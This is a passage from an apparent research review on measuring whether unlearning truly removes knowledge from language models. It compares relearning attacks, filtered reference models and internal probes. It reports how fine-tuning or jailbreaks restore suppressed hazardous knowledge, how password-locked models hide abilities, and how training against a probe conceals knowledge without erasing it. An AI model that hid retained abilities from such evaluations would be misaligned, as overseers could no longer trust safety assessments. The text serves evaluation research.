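The closest is *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, which retrained its 12 unlearned versions of the same Llama model in two ways, on forget-set text and on unrelated tasks. Forget-set text was the stronger technique overall. But methods such as NPO generally resisted it better than RMU did, while RMU could do better against unrelated training. The researchers then repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from another developer. These are its accuracies on hazardous questions:

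| Unlearning method | Before retraining | After training on three unrelated tasks | After training on forget-set text |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 36% | 53%, 60% and 70% | 69% |
| RMU | 32% | 32%, 35% and 36% | 79% |

A tester who used only unrelated training would conclude that RMU had removed far more than NPO, but one who went on to train on forget-set text would conclude the opposite. The gap in recovery between the two kinds of training also depends on the unlearning method. The gap is more than 40 points for RMU, but for NPO one of the unrelated tasks recovered as much as the forget-set text did. The paper cautions against treating robustness as a uniform property.

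Che and colleagues found that further training on unrelated text behaved like some of the input-based techniques. In the later study, however, resistance to adversarial prompts was more closely related to resistance to forget-set training than to resistance to unrelated training. The two studies used different prompts and different sets of unlearning methods, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they do suggest that the groupings depend on which prompts and methods are tested.

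A technique's strength can also depend on the material removed. In the same paper, compressing a model unlearned with NPO by storing its weights at low precision raised its score for forgotten knowledge from 2.1 to 30.3 on MUSE Books, a test of removing the content of books. On WMDP, compression had no effect on NPO.

*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compares unlearning methods on TOFU under several kinds of retraining. Under the strongest kind, the same method ranked best on every forget set and at both model sizes, but the rankings were less stable under weaker kinds. Some conditions recovered nothing from any model, so, as the paper rightly says, they provide no evidence about robustness. Used as a rung on a ladder of probes, such a condition would still fit the cumulative pattern perfectly, because no model could pass it while failing an easier rung.

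The choice of a single base model now looks like a serious limit. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) classified unlearning methods on WMDP by the pattern of damage they caused in four models, and only two methods kept the same class in all four. Gradient ascent, for instance, was classed as causing widespread damage in three models but fell just short of that class in Qwen3-32B. The study measured damage, not recovery, but if an unlearning method affects models differently, the techniques that undo it may well rank differently from model to model too.

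Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem on a wider range of models in *TamperBench*. They tried nine techniques on 21 models, tuning each technique to each model, and measured whether the models would comply with harmful requests. Their results therefore concern trained refusal, not removed knowledge. One kind of further training was the most effective technique on 14 of the 21 models. Its average score was 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.82 and 0.81 for the next two, so even when one technique is usually the strongest, its lead can be too small for the ranking to stay the same across models.

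## Checks against models whose knowledge is known

Even if every elicitation technique ranks a set of unlearned models in the same order, that order could be wrong, and researchers can't check it without knowing how much the models retain. They can instead test an elicitation ladder on models that certainly learned the target facts or certainly never saw them. Retraining a large model without the forget set is impractical, so researchers mostly build these test cases from small models and invented facts.

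### Thirty models with the facts and thirty without

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) used models like these to test 12 metrics of unlearning. They trained 30 versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on material that included TOFU's 10% forget set, and another 30 on similar material without it. The first group's training material presented the facts in varied forms, such as biographies and paraphrases, so a good metric had to detect the facts and not just one wording. Each metric ran from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more knowledge.

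A metric's *faithfulness* is the chance that a randomly chosen model with the facts scores higher than a randomly chosen model without them. A useless metric would get 0.5.

*Robustness* concerns models that a metric has judged to be successfully unlearned. Dorna and colleagues started from about 400 models made with eight unlearning methods. They dropped any that had lost more than 20% of their general usefulness, and any in which the metric still detected the facts. They then retrained the rest on the forget set and compared the rise in each model's score with the rise in a retain model's:

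R = min(1, rise in the retain model ÷ rise in the unlearned model)

The retain model shows how quickly a model learns the facts when they are new to it. Deeb and Roger found that earlier relearning tests lacked this baseline. If the unlearned model's score rises twice as much as the retain model's, R is 0.5.

The other robustness test stores the model's weights at lower precision. This adds no information, so a higher score afterwards suggests that the metric had missed something:

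Q = min(1, score before ÷ score after)

(The paper's text swaps the labels "before" and "after", but that labelling would give a metric a perfect score for such a rise.) Robustness is the harmonic mean of R and Q, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of robustness and faithfulness.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Q (low precision) | R (relearning) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
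| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Word overlap with the answer (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE, paraphrased version | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE, jailbreak version | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.69 |

The truth ratio, on which TOFU's main score depends, best distinguished the two groups. But models that counted as unlearned by this metric often regained the facts much faster than the retain model learned them. Extraction strength was the best metric overall. It measures how little of the true answer a tester must supply before the model completes the rest. Because this is a graded measure of help, the result is mildly encouraging for ladders.

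The results for the three versions of ROUGE are less encouraging. If a jailbreak were a stronger probe than a paraphrase, it should have separated the groups better, but it did slightly worse. With 30 models in each group, though, each faithfulness score has a standard error of about 0.05, so the order of the three versions is uncertain.

This design also tests only whether a metric can distinguish a model that has the facts from one that doesn't. A measure of depth must also rank the models in between, and nobody knows the correct ranking for the 400 unlearned models. Later work has reused the design with the same limitation. Lee and colleagues used it to compare 20 metrics, and *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applied it to models that handle both images and text.

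Testers can tell when unlearning has gone too far by comparing the result with a retain model, which never learned the facts. On a scale where a higher score means less remaining knowledge, the retain model scored 0.31, SimNPO 0.32 and gradient difference 0.97. A tester who assumed that a higher score meant better removal would pick gradient difference, even though it left the model least like the retain model.

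All these models learned the facts through fine-tuning, which may make the facts unusually easy to remove. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) tested models that process images, comparing real faces and landmarks with invented ones learned through fine-tuning. During unlearning, performance collapsed much more quickly on the invented ones than on the real ones. A metric that works on TOFU might therefore still fail on knowledge from pretraining.

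### How exact the reference is

A retain model is only an approximate standard, because retraining it changes the results. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* taught invented facts to nine small models and trained matching retain models on the same data without the facts to be forgotten. Repeated runs gave 45 cases. Training the retain models again changed their loss on individual facts, and for about one fact in ten the change was more than 0.93 nats, a factor of 2.5 in probability. An unlearned model that differs from its retain model by less than this may be as close as a second retain model would be.

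The researchers also ran their tests on the reference models, which had never seen the forgotten facts. With the pass marks they had first chosen, the reference passed every test in only one of the 45 cases, so an unlearned model's failure on those tests would have been very weak evidence that it still knew the facts.

Matching the reference on the phrasings used in training was also weak evidence of removal. Some unlearned models came close to it on those phrasings, but on new paraphrases their loss on the forgotten facts was on average 2.82 nats lower than that of a model that had never learned them, which corresponds to about 17 times the probability.

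A statistical screen worked better. It checks whether a model finds the forgotten facts easier than similar invented facts that nobody ever taught it. The screen rejected the model that still had all the facts in all 45 cases, and accepted the reference in 44. But it needs enough untaught facts for comparison. With *m* forgotten facts and *n* untaught ones, the smallest p-value the test can produce is

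1 ÷ C(m + n, m)

where C(m + n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from m + n. Four of each gives 1/70. Testing 20 unlearned models together required a p-value of 1/400 or less, so the screen could not have rejected any of them, however much they remembered. With 16 untaught facts the minimum fell to 1/4,845, and the screen rejected 498 of 820 models.

The researchers then made a model with knowledge of the facts and lowered its output scores for the correct answers. In 12 of the 45 cases, the model passed every test that did not involve retraining.

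### Recovering a fact or teaching it

Retraining can uncover knowledge that such tests miss, provided that the model is not learning the facts anew. To rule this out, Deeb and Roger retrained the model on one set of unlearned facts, T, and tested it on an independent set, V, so any gain on V must come from information still in the weights. The method works because unlearning hid both sets together, so recovering one tends to recover the other.

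They measured the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

Retraining the original model as well accounts for any improvement from practice with the question format. However, the formula doesn't correct for guessing on four-choice questions. If the original model scores 65%, an unlearned model that knows nothing would have a recovery rate of about 38% by guessing. In that case, a rate of 88%, the lowest reported for facts from pretraining, would still mean that about 80% of the accuracy above chance had come back.

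This check depends on T and V being independent, which Deeb and Roger tried to ensure in different ways. For MMLU, they put different subjects in the two sets. They filtered WMDP because some of its questions rely on the same information and others test skills. They also made up random birthdays, whose independence is easiest to check. A model that had never learned any of the birthdays reached at most 31.2% on V after training on T, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

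They also built a case in which they knew the facts were only hidden. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%. The method therefore detected the hidden knowledge, at least when it was hidden in this one artificial way.

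A failure to recover V proves much less. Deeb and Roger point out that unlearning might hide each fact in a separate part of the model, so that exposing T would not help recover V. The design is also hard to apply to skills such as programming, which do not divide into independent facts. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* suggests that most skills rest on facts that could be removed, such as the syntax of a programming language, but independent sets of those facts would still be hard to find.

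Other researchers adopted the same requirement in looser forms. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) assumes that the retraining data do not directly answer the test questions. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares the unlearned model with one retrained from scratch, which ideally should not produce the target after training on harmless data. Text on an unrelated subject is the strictest choice because it cannot teach the answers, so the near-complete recovery that Doshi and Stickland found with such text is good evidence of suppression. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) partly explains this recovery using networks that learn logical clauses. In these networks, unrelated training tended to move the weights back along the path that unlearning had taken, which random drift would not do.

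Feng and colleagues, who found that TOFU fails the independence test, argue that even a prompt can teach a model the answers it is being tested on. An adversarial prompt of 100 tokens can hold about 1,500 bits of information, and they estimate that 1,430 bits would be enough to produce the accuracy one such prompt achieved on WMDP's biology questions. The answers could therefore have fit in the prompt, but they probably weren't there, because its creators optimized it on fewer than ten questions, which gave it little chance to pick up the answers to more than a thousand others.

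Feng and colleagues also describe a case in which retraining an RMU model on five examples from the retain set raised its biology accuracy from 29.9% to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. The five examples are unlikely to have taught the model that much biology. They recommend that testers limit how much information a test can supply and report the limit. On a ladder, testers would report how much each rung could improve the score of a model that had never learned the subject.

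### Matching answers with different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean about as well as possible. Yet when they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained only to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The same pattern appeared with arithmetic, where multiplication and division were the abilities to remove.

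A ladder made only of prompts would give nearly the same result for all three models, since their outputs nearly match, but a retraining rung would separate them. The models were small, and Korean made up half of the bilingual model's training text, so the size of the difference may not carry over to a narrow subject in a large model. Still, one clear case is enough to show that identical answers do not guarantee removal.

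### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu and colleagues classify unlearning by whether brief relearning restores the forgotten material and whether the retain set has suffered.

| | Relearning restores the forget set | Relearning fails to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Retain set intact | Common after a single request | The ideal; absent from the main experiments |
| Retain set damaged | Common after many requests | Common with aggressive updates |

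In the main experiments, relearning used the forget set itself, so the results mix recovered knowledge with new learning. One model scored 78.9% on the forget set originally and 83.8% after unlearning and relearning. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning may have strengthened useful features, but the model had also just received more training on the forget set. In either case, the extra five points cannot be recovered knowledge. Comparing the model with one trained on the data for the first time, as *OpenUnlearning* does, would show how much of the rest of the gain was new learning.

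They also report "seemingly irreversible" forgetting without catastrophic damage. A method that changes only selected weights lowered forget-set accuracy from 78.9% to 37.8%, and relearning raised it only to 46.9%. In a second run, accuracy fell to 27.8% and relearning raised it to 31.5%. But these runs relearned on retain-set data and unrelated data, whereas in the main experiments a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. The forgetting may look irreversible because the test was weaker. Retain-set accuracy also fell by 10 and 14 points in the two runs, so "intact" overstates the models' condition.

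Damage to a model makes low recovery hard to interpret. According to *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, three badly damaged versions of Llama-3.1-8B regained at most 1.2 points after relearning, while two versions of Zephyr in the same damage class regained about 27 points. Before relearning, a tester might have concluded that the knowledge in all five was destroyed.

### Models that never read the dangerous text

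For hazardous knowledge, the closest equivalent to a retain model is a model trained on filtered data. *Deep Ignorance* trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The models have the same architecture and amount of training, so they are close to the matched pair that WMDP lacks.

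The researchers compared the filtered models with models trained with circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles hidden states on hazardous text. This is a rare chance to compare how ignorance and suppression affect results on different rungs.

| Test | Filtered models | Circuit-broken models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain multiple-choice questions | Somewhat more correct answers | Fewer |
| Scoring each answer without showing the options | Slightly fewer correct answers, near chance | Slightly more |
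| Worked examples before the question | More correct answers | Fewer |
| A passage containing the answer | Answer well | Mostly fail |
| Training on unrelated text | No change | Knowledge returns quickly |
| Training on text about biological threats | Resist for up to 10,000 steps | Resist for far less |

The suppressed models scored lower than models that had never been trained on the material, both on plain multiple-choice questions and when given worked examples. A tester who stopped there would rank the two groups' depth of removal in the wrong order. Only training exposed the difference clearly, and training on unrelated text did so without risk of teaching the answers. This supports including retraining in a ladder of probes, but it undermines the idea that each prompt-based rung brings the tester closer to the truth.

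In the passage test, a filtered model can still get the answer from the text, whereas circuit breaking interferes with how a model processes the whole subject.

Filtered models are imperfect references, however, because a filter that removes obvious documents can leave the same information scattered in others. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) note that the early language model GPT-2 learned some basic French from short quotations in English documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens (words or pieces of words), using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and compared the results with those of filtering whole documents.

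They expressed the effect of filtering as an equivalent reduction in training computation. On medical text, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were filtered out, the equivalent was about 1/30. Both models count as "filtered", but the first had learned far less medicine, so a tester would have to establish how much a reference model knows before relying on it. *DETER* (2026) also warns that models can acquire the target knowledge even after sophisticated filtering.

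*DETER* also complicates the use of retraining as a measure of depth. It reports that models whose medical knowledge was suppressed during pretraining were substantially harder to teach medicine than models trained on filtered data alone. A model can therefore resist retraining more than one that has simply not been trained on the material.

Researchers can also build the opposite kind of reference, a model trained to hide an ability it certainly has. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* found that fine-tuning usually exposes such abilities but may be unreliable without good examples of the task.

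### Public safety judgments

A developer could in principle argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. *Deep Ignorance* cites several papers that would count resistance to many forms of tampering as strong evidence for such a claim. But the developers' statements it quotes from 2025 assume that the ability may be present. Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make weapons. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution.

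Developers mention filtering in public accounts of their safety work, and Rathi and Radford write that most leading laboratories do some of it. But *Deep Ignorance* reviewed such accounts in 2025 and found no precise details of what the developers had filtered, how much they had removed or how they had checked the result. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the filtering resembles the kind that left a factor of 30 or the kind that left a factor of 7,000.

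*Deep Ignorance*, several of whose authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute, publishes its filters, models and tests. The models are research tools, trained only until the unfiltered version passed 50% on WMDP's biology questions, and the paper does not claim that they would be safe at the scale of a commercial system. The researchers also caution that the 10,000 steps of retraining in their main result are not a large barrier, because anyone able to retrain a model for 100 steps could probably continue for thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the shortage of good training text to matter more, and note that WMDP's data and questions cost over $200,000 to produce.

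## Measurements inside the model

A tester who has a model's weights can look for surviving knowledge in its hidden states instead of in its answers. This could help check an elicitation ladder. If needing a stronger technique means the removal was deeper, models that recover their knowledge only after retraining should hold less of it in their hidden states than models that recover it when a tester rewords the question. The check depends on how accurate the internal measurement is, and researchers have only recently begun to test such measurements.

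### How the Unlearning Depth Score works

Lee and colleagues base their Unlearning Depth Score on activation patching, which copies hidden states from one model into another while both process the same text. They use the unlearned model, a retain model and a full model trained on all the data. The full model always receives the copied states because it can turn the knowledge into words.

Suppose the question is what genre an invented author writes in, and the answer is "historical fiction".

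1. The researchers give the full model the question and the correct answer. They record the log-probability it assigns to each token of "historical fiction", given the correct words before it.
2. At one layer, they replace its hidden states at the positions where it predicts those tokens with the retain model's, and record how far the average log-probability falls. They repeat this for every layer. If the fall exceeds 0.05, the layer counts as carrying the knowledge.
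3. They do the same with the unlearned model's hidden states. If unlearning erased the fact, these should cause as large a fall as the retain model's did. If the fact is intact, the log-probability should hardly change.
4. Dividing the second fall by the first gives the share erased at that layer, limited to between 0 and 1. The score for the fact is the average of these shares, with each layer weighted by the fall in step 2.

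In symbols, with Δ¹ for the fall caused by the retain model's states and Δ² for the fall caused by the unlearned model's:

score = Σ Δ¹ × share erased ÷ Σ Δ¹, where share erased = Δ² ÷ Δ¹

Averaging over facts gives the model's score. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means it is as absent as in the retain model. These are some of the layers for "historical fiction" in a model that had learned to prefer "I don't know" answers:

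| Layer (0 to 15) | Fall with retain model's states | Fall with unlearned model's states | Share erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.11 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.11 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.23 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.25 |

With the layers in between, the score for this fact is 0.209, so most of the knowledge survived.

Despite its name, the score is a weighted average across layers, not a count of them. The later layers have the most weight, and the last one has 40% of the total for the five layers shown. A model that had erased the fact completely at the last layer and nowhere else would score about 0.40 on these five, and so would a model that had erased 40% of it at every layer. Because of the limit at 1, a badly damaged model can cause a larger fall than the retain model and still get a perfect score.

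### The known-answer check

Lee and colleagues tested the score on models that had never seen some or all of TOFU's 10% forget set.

| Share of the forget set the model had not seen | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 0.153 | 0.151 | 0.101 |
| 50% | 0.496 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first and last rows follow from how the score is built, because the full model's own states cannot change its answers and the model in the last row is the retain model that sets the scale. The middle rows are the real test, and they are close to the right values at all three sizes, though not exact. The 8B model averaged 0.455, so the facts it had never seen averaged at most 0.91, even if all the others scored 0.

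The models in the middle rows had learned some facts in full and others not at all, so an average near 0.5 shows that the score can be used to count missing facts. It doesn't show that a fact with a score of 0.5 is half erased, and nobody has a model in which every fact is known to be half erased.

### Comparison with 19 other metrics

Lee and colleagues then compared 20 metrics by faithfulness and robustness, the two criteria from *OpenUnlearning*, using 150 unlearned models made with eight methods.

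| Metric | Faithfulness | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | 0.971 | 0.932 | 0.951 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.879 | 0.902 |
| Extraction strength | 0.891 | 0.859 | 0.875 |
| Fisher information | 0.712 | 0.721 | 0.716 |
| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.379 | 0.542 |
| Centered kernel alignment (CKA) | 0.648 | 0.026 | 0.051 |

The logit lens converts a hidden state directly into word probabilities using the model's own final step, skipping the layers in between. It gave "historical fiction" an erasure score of 0.801, compared with 0.209 from patching. To explain the difference, Lee and colleagues propose that unlearning had shifted the hidden states into a form that the final step could not decode but the remaining layers could still correct.

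CKA compares the overall geometry of two models' hidden states, and Fisher information measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to each weight. Xu and colleagues use both to judge whether forgetting is reversible. Both measures have poor faithfulness here, which suggests that they track the amount a model has changed more than the knowledge it contains.

The depth score's lead over the truth ratio in faithfulness is small. With 30 models that had learned the facts and 30 that hadn't, each figure has a standard error of 0.02 to 0.03. The lead in robustness is much larger, but Lee and colleagues changed the robustness formulas so that a metric also loses points if its value falls after an intervention. The paraphrased version of ROUGE scored 0.72 overall in Dorna and colleagues' comparison and only 0.21 in Lee and colleagues'. The new formulas, the different set of models or both could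 explain the difference, so the exact ranking of the metrics shouldn't be given much weight.

### Depth by question type

One model, trained to answer "I don't know", had an overall depth score of 0.076. The score depended strongly on the type of question.

| Type of answer | Questions | Depth score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 21 | 0.624 |
| Person's name | 15 | 0.025 |
| Book or other title | 88 | 0.038 |
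| Biographical detail | 75 | 0.049 |
| Description | 162 | 0.042 |

The 21 yes/no questions account for almost half of the overall score. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" effectively denies a yes/no answer and so changes deeper layers, but does not deny an answer that is a name or a title.

The method of measurement could also explain the difference. In a yes/no answer, the key word comes first, where the model has learned to write "I don't know". In most other answers, the key phrase comes later, and the tester supplies the correct words before it, such as "The author's full name is", so the measurement is taken after the point where the model would have declined. If so, the difference depends less on how deeply the model stores each type of fact than on how much of the answer the tester supplies. Internal measurements can therefore have a version of the prompt-difficulty problem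 too.

Depth measured in layers also varies between facts. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reversed the patching by copying hidden states from a model that knew TOFU's forget set into one that had never seen it. The second model's accuracy on the answer tokens rose from 0.61 to 1.00. Copying the last layer's state leaves the second model almost nothing to compute, so the earliest layer at which copying works is more informative. That layer differed widely between inputs, and a single depth number for the whole model hides this variation.

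Most unlearning seems to act in a model's later layers. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), hidden states stayed almost the same through the first two-thirds of the layers, then changed sharply.

### J-Access

*Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an internal measurement can predict what happens when someone retrains the model. The measure, J-Access, uses questions that point to, but don't name, an author the model was made to forget. It applies the Jacobian lens to hidden states from a band of middle-to-late layers to estimate which words they would lead to. The lens multiplies each hidden state by the average effect that a change at that layer has on a later one, then converts the result into a score for each word. The author counts as accessible if any part of the name is among the ten highest-scoring words.

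J-Access considers only questions on which the model does not say the name, and places the result between two reference models:

J-Access = (rate in unlearned model − rate in retain model) ÷ (rate in original model − rate in retain model)

If the name was accessible on 80% of these questions in the original model, 30% in the retain model and 65% in the unlearned model, J-Access would be 35 ÷ 50 = 0.70. Its scale is the reverse of the depth score's, so 0 means the knowledge is no more accessible in the unlearned model than in the retain model.

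Song and colleagues applied J-Access to 398 publicly released models that had unlearned TOFU's 10% forget set by eight methods. The median score was 0.69, and 85% of the models scored above the retain model, 73% significantly so. Across models, J-Access had a rank correlation of −0.72 with the Unlearning Depth Score. This is good agreement for two measures that work so differently, but they share only about half of the variation in rank.

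One reason for caution about the Jacobian lens is that it was less accurate than the simpler logit lens when Kim and colleagues used three lenses to find the layer at which an answer is fully formed. They suspect that lenses fitted to extra data can predict the answer before the model has finished forming it. Song and colleagues did check for false readings, and found no signal for invented authors that the models had never seen.

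### Predicting which models recover

For the recovery test, Song and colleagues retrained selected models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on the rest. They gave the retain model the same training so they could subtract its gains.

| Outcome compared with J-Access before retraining | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Steps needed to recover | −0.70 |
| Share of facts recovered, beyond the retain model's | 0.35 |
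| The same, allowing for forget quality and general usefulness | 0.33 |
| The same, within each unlearning method | 0.45 |
| The same, within each method, counting words from the answers as well as names | 0.71 |
| Share recovered, only in models with acceptable forget quality | 0.18 |

Models with more accessible knowledge recovered in fewer steps, but the correlation of −0.70 may partly reflect their starting points. A model counted as recovered when the average probability of the right answers reached half the original model's level, and a lightly unlearned model starts closer to that threshold. The published adjustment for forget quality applies to the share of facts recovered, not the number of steps, and the correlation for that share is weaker even before the adjustment.

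The 0.18 matters most in practice because developers would not release a model that failed ordinary tests of forgetting. They need a measure that distinguishes among the models that pass, and J-Access did this poorly.

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, found a similar relation with a different measure. Across three model families, their measure had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.71 with the success of fine-tuning attacks, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a standard test of whether a model was trained on a text.

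### Predicting which facts return

J-Access barely predicted which facts would return after retraining. Given one fact that returned and one that didn't, the version that Song and colleagues had specified in advance ranked the pair correctly 50.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The version that included words from the answers was correct 55.5% of the time. The best predictor was the probability the model assigned to the answer before retraining, at 58.2%. Adding J-Access to the other predictors improved them by 0.0002.

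Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a pathway that many facts share, and that retraining on a few facts reopens it for the rest. This fits Deeb and Roger's finding that retraining on one set of facts recovers an independent set. If so, which facts return would depend mostly on what happens during retraining. The returning facts may also differ from one run to the next, and then no measurement taken beforehand could predict them well.

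Individual facts seem to leave traces. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, taught a small model invented facts, let it partly forget them while it trained on other material, and then taught them again. Facts it had learned before took about 18% fewer updates than facts it had never seen. The advantage also held over a control group in which the same names and answers had appeared, but never together. But this was an average over 192 facts, and an average difference of that size can exist even when nobody can predict which facts will return. The model had also forgotten the facts through ordinary training rather than unlearning.

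Predicting which individual facts will return has worked somewhat better in a much simpler system. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) studied knowledge-graph embeddings, which store each person, place or relation as a list of numbers. The predicted recovery of 1,000 forgotten facts correlated at 0.53 with their actual recovery, though the rank correlation was only 0.21. The top fifth of facts by predicted recovery recovered by 0.459 on average and the bottom fifth by 0.003, so the method mainly identified a group of facts at high risk of returning. The method used the specific update about to be applied to the system, which an auditor of a language model would not normally know.

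### When the measure becomes a training target

If high J-Access means easy recovery, developers might try to lower it during unlearning. Song and colleagues did so by adding a penalty for accessible knowledge to the training objective. The table compares the results with ordinary unlearned models, grouped as deep or shallow by the Unlearning Depth Score.

| Model | J-Access | Depth score | Facts recovered after retraining |
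|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 28.3% |
| Penalty of 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 34.7% |
| Penalty of 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 38.7% |
| Gradient difference, deep | 0.09 | 0.97 | 2.5% |
| Gradient difference, shallow | 0.62 | 0.34 | 80.0% |
| RMU, deep | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.0% |
| RMU, shallow | 0.59 | 0.17 | 69.5% |

The penalty lowered J-Access but raised recovery by about ten points. Song and colleagues conclude that training with the penalty had made the knowledge harder for J-Access to detect without deleting it. The effect is modest and comes from three runs at each setting, but a developer who relied on J-Access would have chosen the worst of the three models. The depth score hardly changed, so it wouldn't have helped.

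For the ordinary models, the depth score predicted recovery very well. Recovery was almost zero in the deep groups and 70% or more in the shallow ones. This is the strongest evidence that the score measures something with practical consequences. But nobody had trained those models to improve their scores, and the score might lose its value too if somebody did.

A penalty may work better if the measurement adapts as the model changes. *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, by Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), which shares its main title with the 2025 paper on inference from related facts, describes an unlearning method called PARS. During unlearning, PARS keeps training decoders to extract the forgotten text from several layers, and trains the model so that the decoders fail. On news articles, the score for reproducing forgotten text after retraining was 26.8 with PARS, compared with 41.3 for a version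 of NPO designed to resist retraining. (The paper describes this as a 61% reduction, but the figures in its table give 35%.) On TOFU, PARS initially scored 13.0 on a measure of remaining knowledge, where lower is better, compared with 18.6 for ordinary NPO, but after retraining both scored 20.4.

### Hidden-state leakage

Reisizadeh and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why a model's hidden state can still encode an answer that the model doesn't output. A language model's final step turns a hidden state into a score for every word, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the answer affects the hidden state only along a direction that shifts all the scores equally, it cannot affect the output.

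Let S be the meaning of the answer, R the hidden state, C the preceding text and Z the next word. Under their assumptions,

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ)

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ) ÷ τ²)

Here μ is the average position of the hidden state along the chosen direction for each meaning, N(μ) measures how widely those positions spread, and τ² is the variance of the noise. ε measures how unequally the word scores respond to that direction. When ε is 0, the output contains no information about S, but the hidden state can contain any amount. The proof shows that this gap is possible but does not show that unlearning usually creates one.

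To look for the gap in practice, the researchers trained a decoder for each layer on 80% of the forget-set questions and tested it on the remaining 20%. On TOFU, nearly every method left more information in the hidden states than in the answers. On hazardous biology, RMU had done better than NPO and SimNPO on multiple-choice questions, but the decoders recovered more information from the RMU model's hidden states. The decoders seem to have detected information that Li and colleagues' simple classifiers missed.

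These decoders need a control because they can learn answers from their training questions. Each has a separate weight for every combination of vocabulary word and hidden-state dimension, and training on some questions about a TOFU author may help it answer others about the same author. Training the same decoder on a retain model's hidden states would show how much of its accuracy comes from this learning rather than from information left in the unlearned model.

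### Information decomposition and memorised text

Goel and colleagues measure residual knowledge in bits. They estimate how much information the hidden states contain about whether a text belonged to the forget set. They count information found only in the original model's states as unlearned, and information also found in the unlearned model's states as residual. To estimate the residual information, they train one simple classifier on each model and require the two classifiers to agree.

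For Llama 8B on TOFU, residual knowledge was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU, compared with 0.002 in a model retrained without the forget set. The retrained model's near-zero score is a useful check on the measure. The estimate is a lower bound, so a high value is strong evidence that some knowledge remains, but a low value doesn't show that none does.

However, membership does not establish knowledge, because a model might recognise a question about an author without being able to answer it. The measure suits TOFU because the forgotten and retained authors are so alike. With hazardous biology, almost any language model's hidden states would distinguish a virology question from a history question, even if the model knew no virology. Residual knowledge would therefore look high unless the comparison texts were closely matched.

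In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) studied passages that models can recite, such as the opening of a software licence. They trained a classifier to distinguish several memorised passages from paraphrases, then tested it on a passage it had not seen. To account for ordinary differences in wording, they subtracted its accuracy at distinguishing two paraphrases that the model had not memorised. The difference averaged between 0.19 and 0.35 across three models. One model had a difference of 0.32, but an untrained version with random weights still had 0.19, so more than half of the apparent trace of memory in that model could come from the architecture and the texts.

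They also found that, after one kind of unlearning, a new classifier labelled every test passage incorrectly. An audit could mistake this 0% accuracy for complete erasure, but reversing the classifier's answers makes all of them right, so the hidden states still separated the two groups perfectly.

### Whether readable information is usable

A critic could object that finding information in hidden states doesn't show that the model can use it. Rupa and Andy's own results support this objection. When they removed the direction that their classifier read, its advantage at that layer fell from 0.64 to 0.16, but the model still recited the passages almost as well as before. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) similarly found that removing features used by both a classifier and the model changed the model's output far more than removing features used only by the classifier. *Causality ≠ Decodability,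 and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects and found that some hidden states revealed the count but had no effect on the answer, while others changed the answer although a classifier could read little from them.

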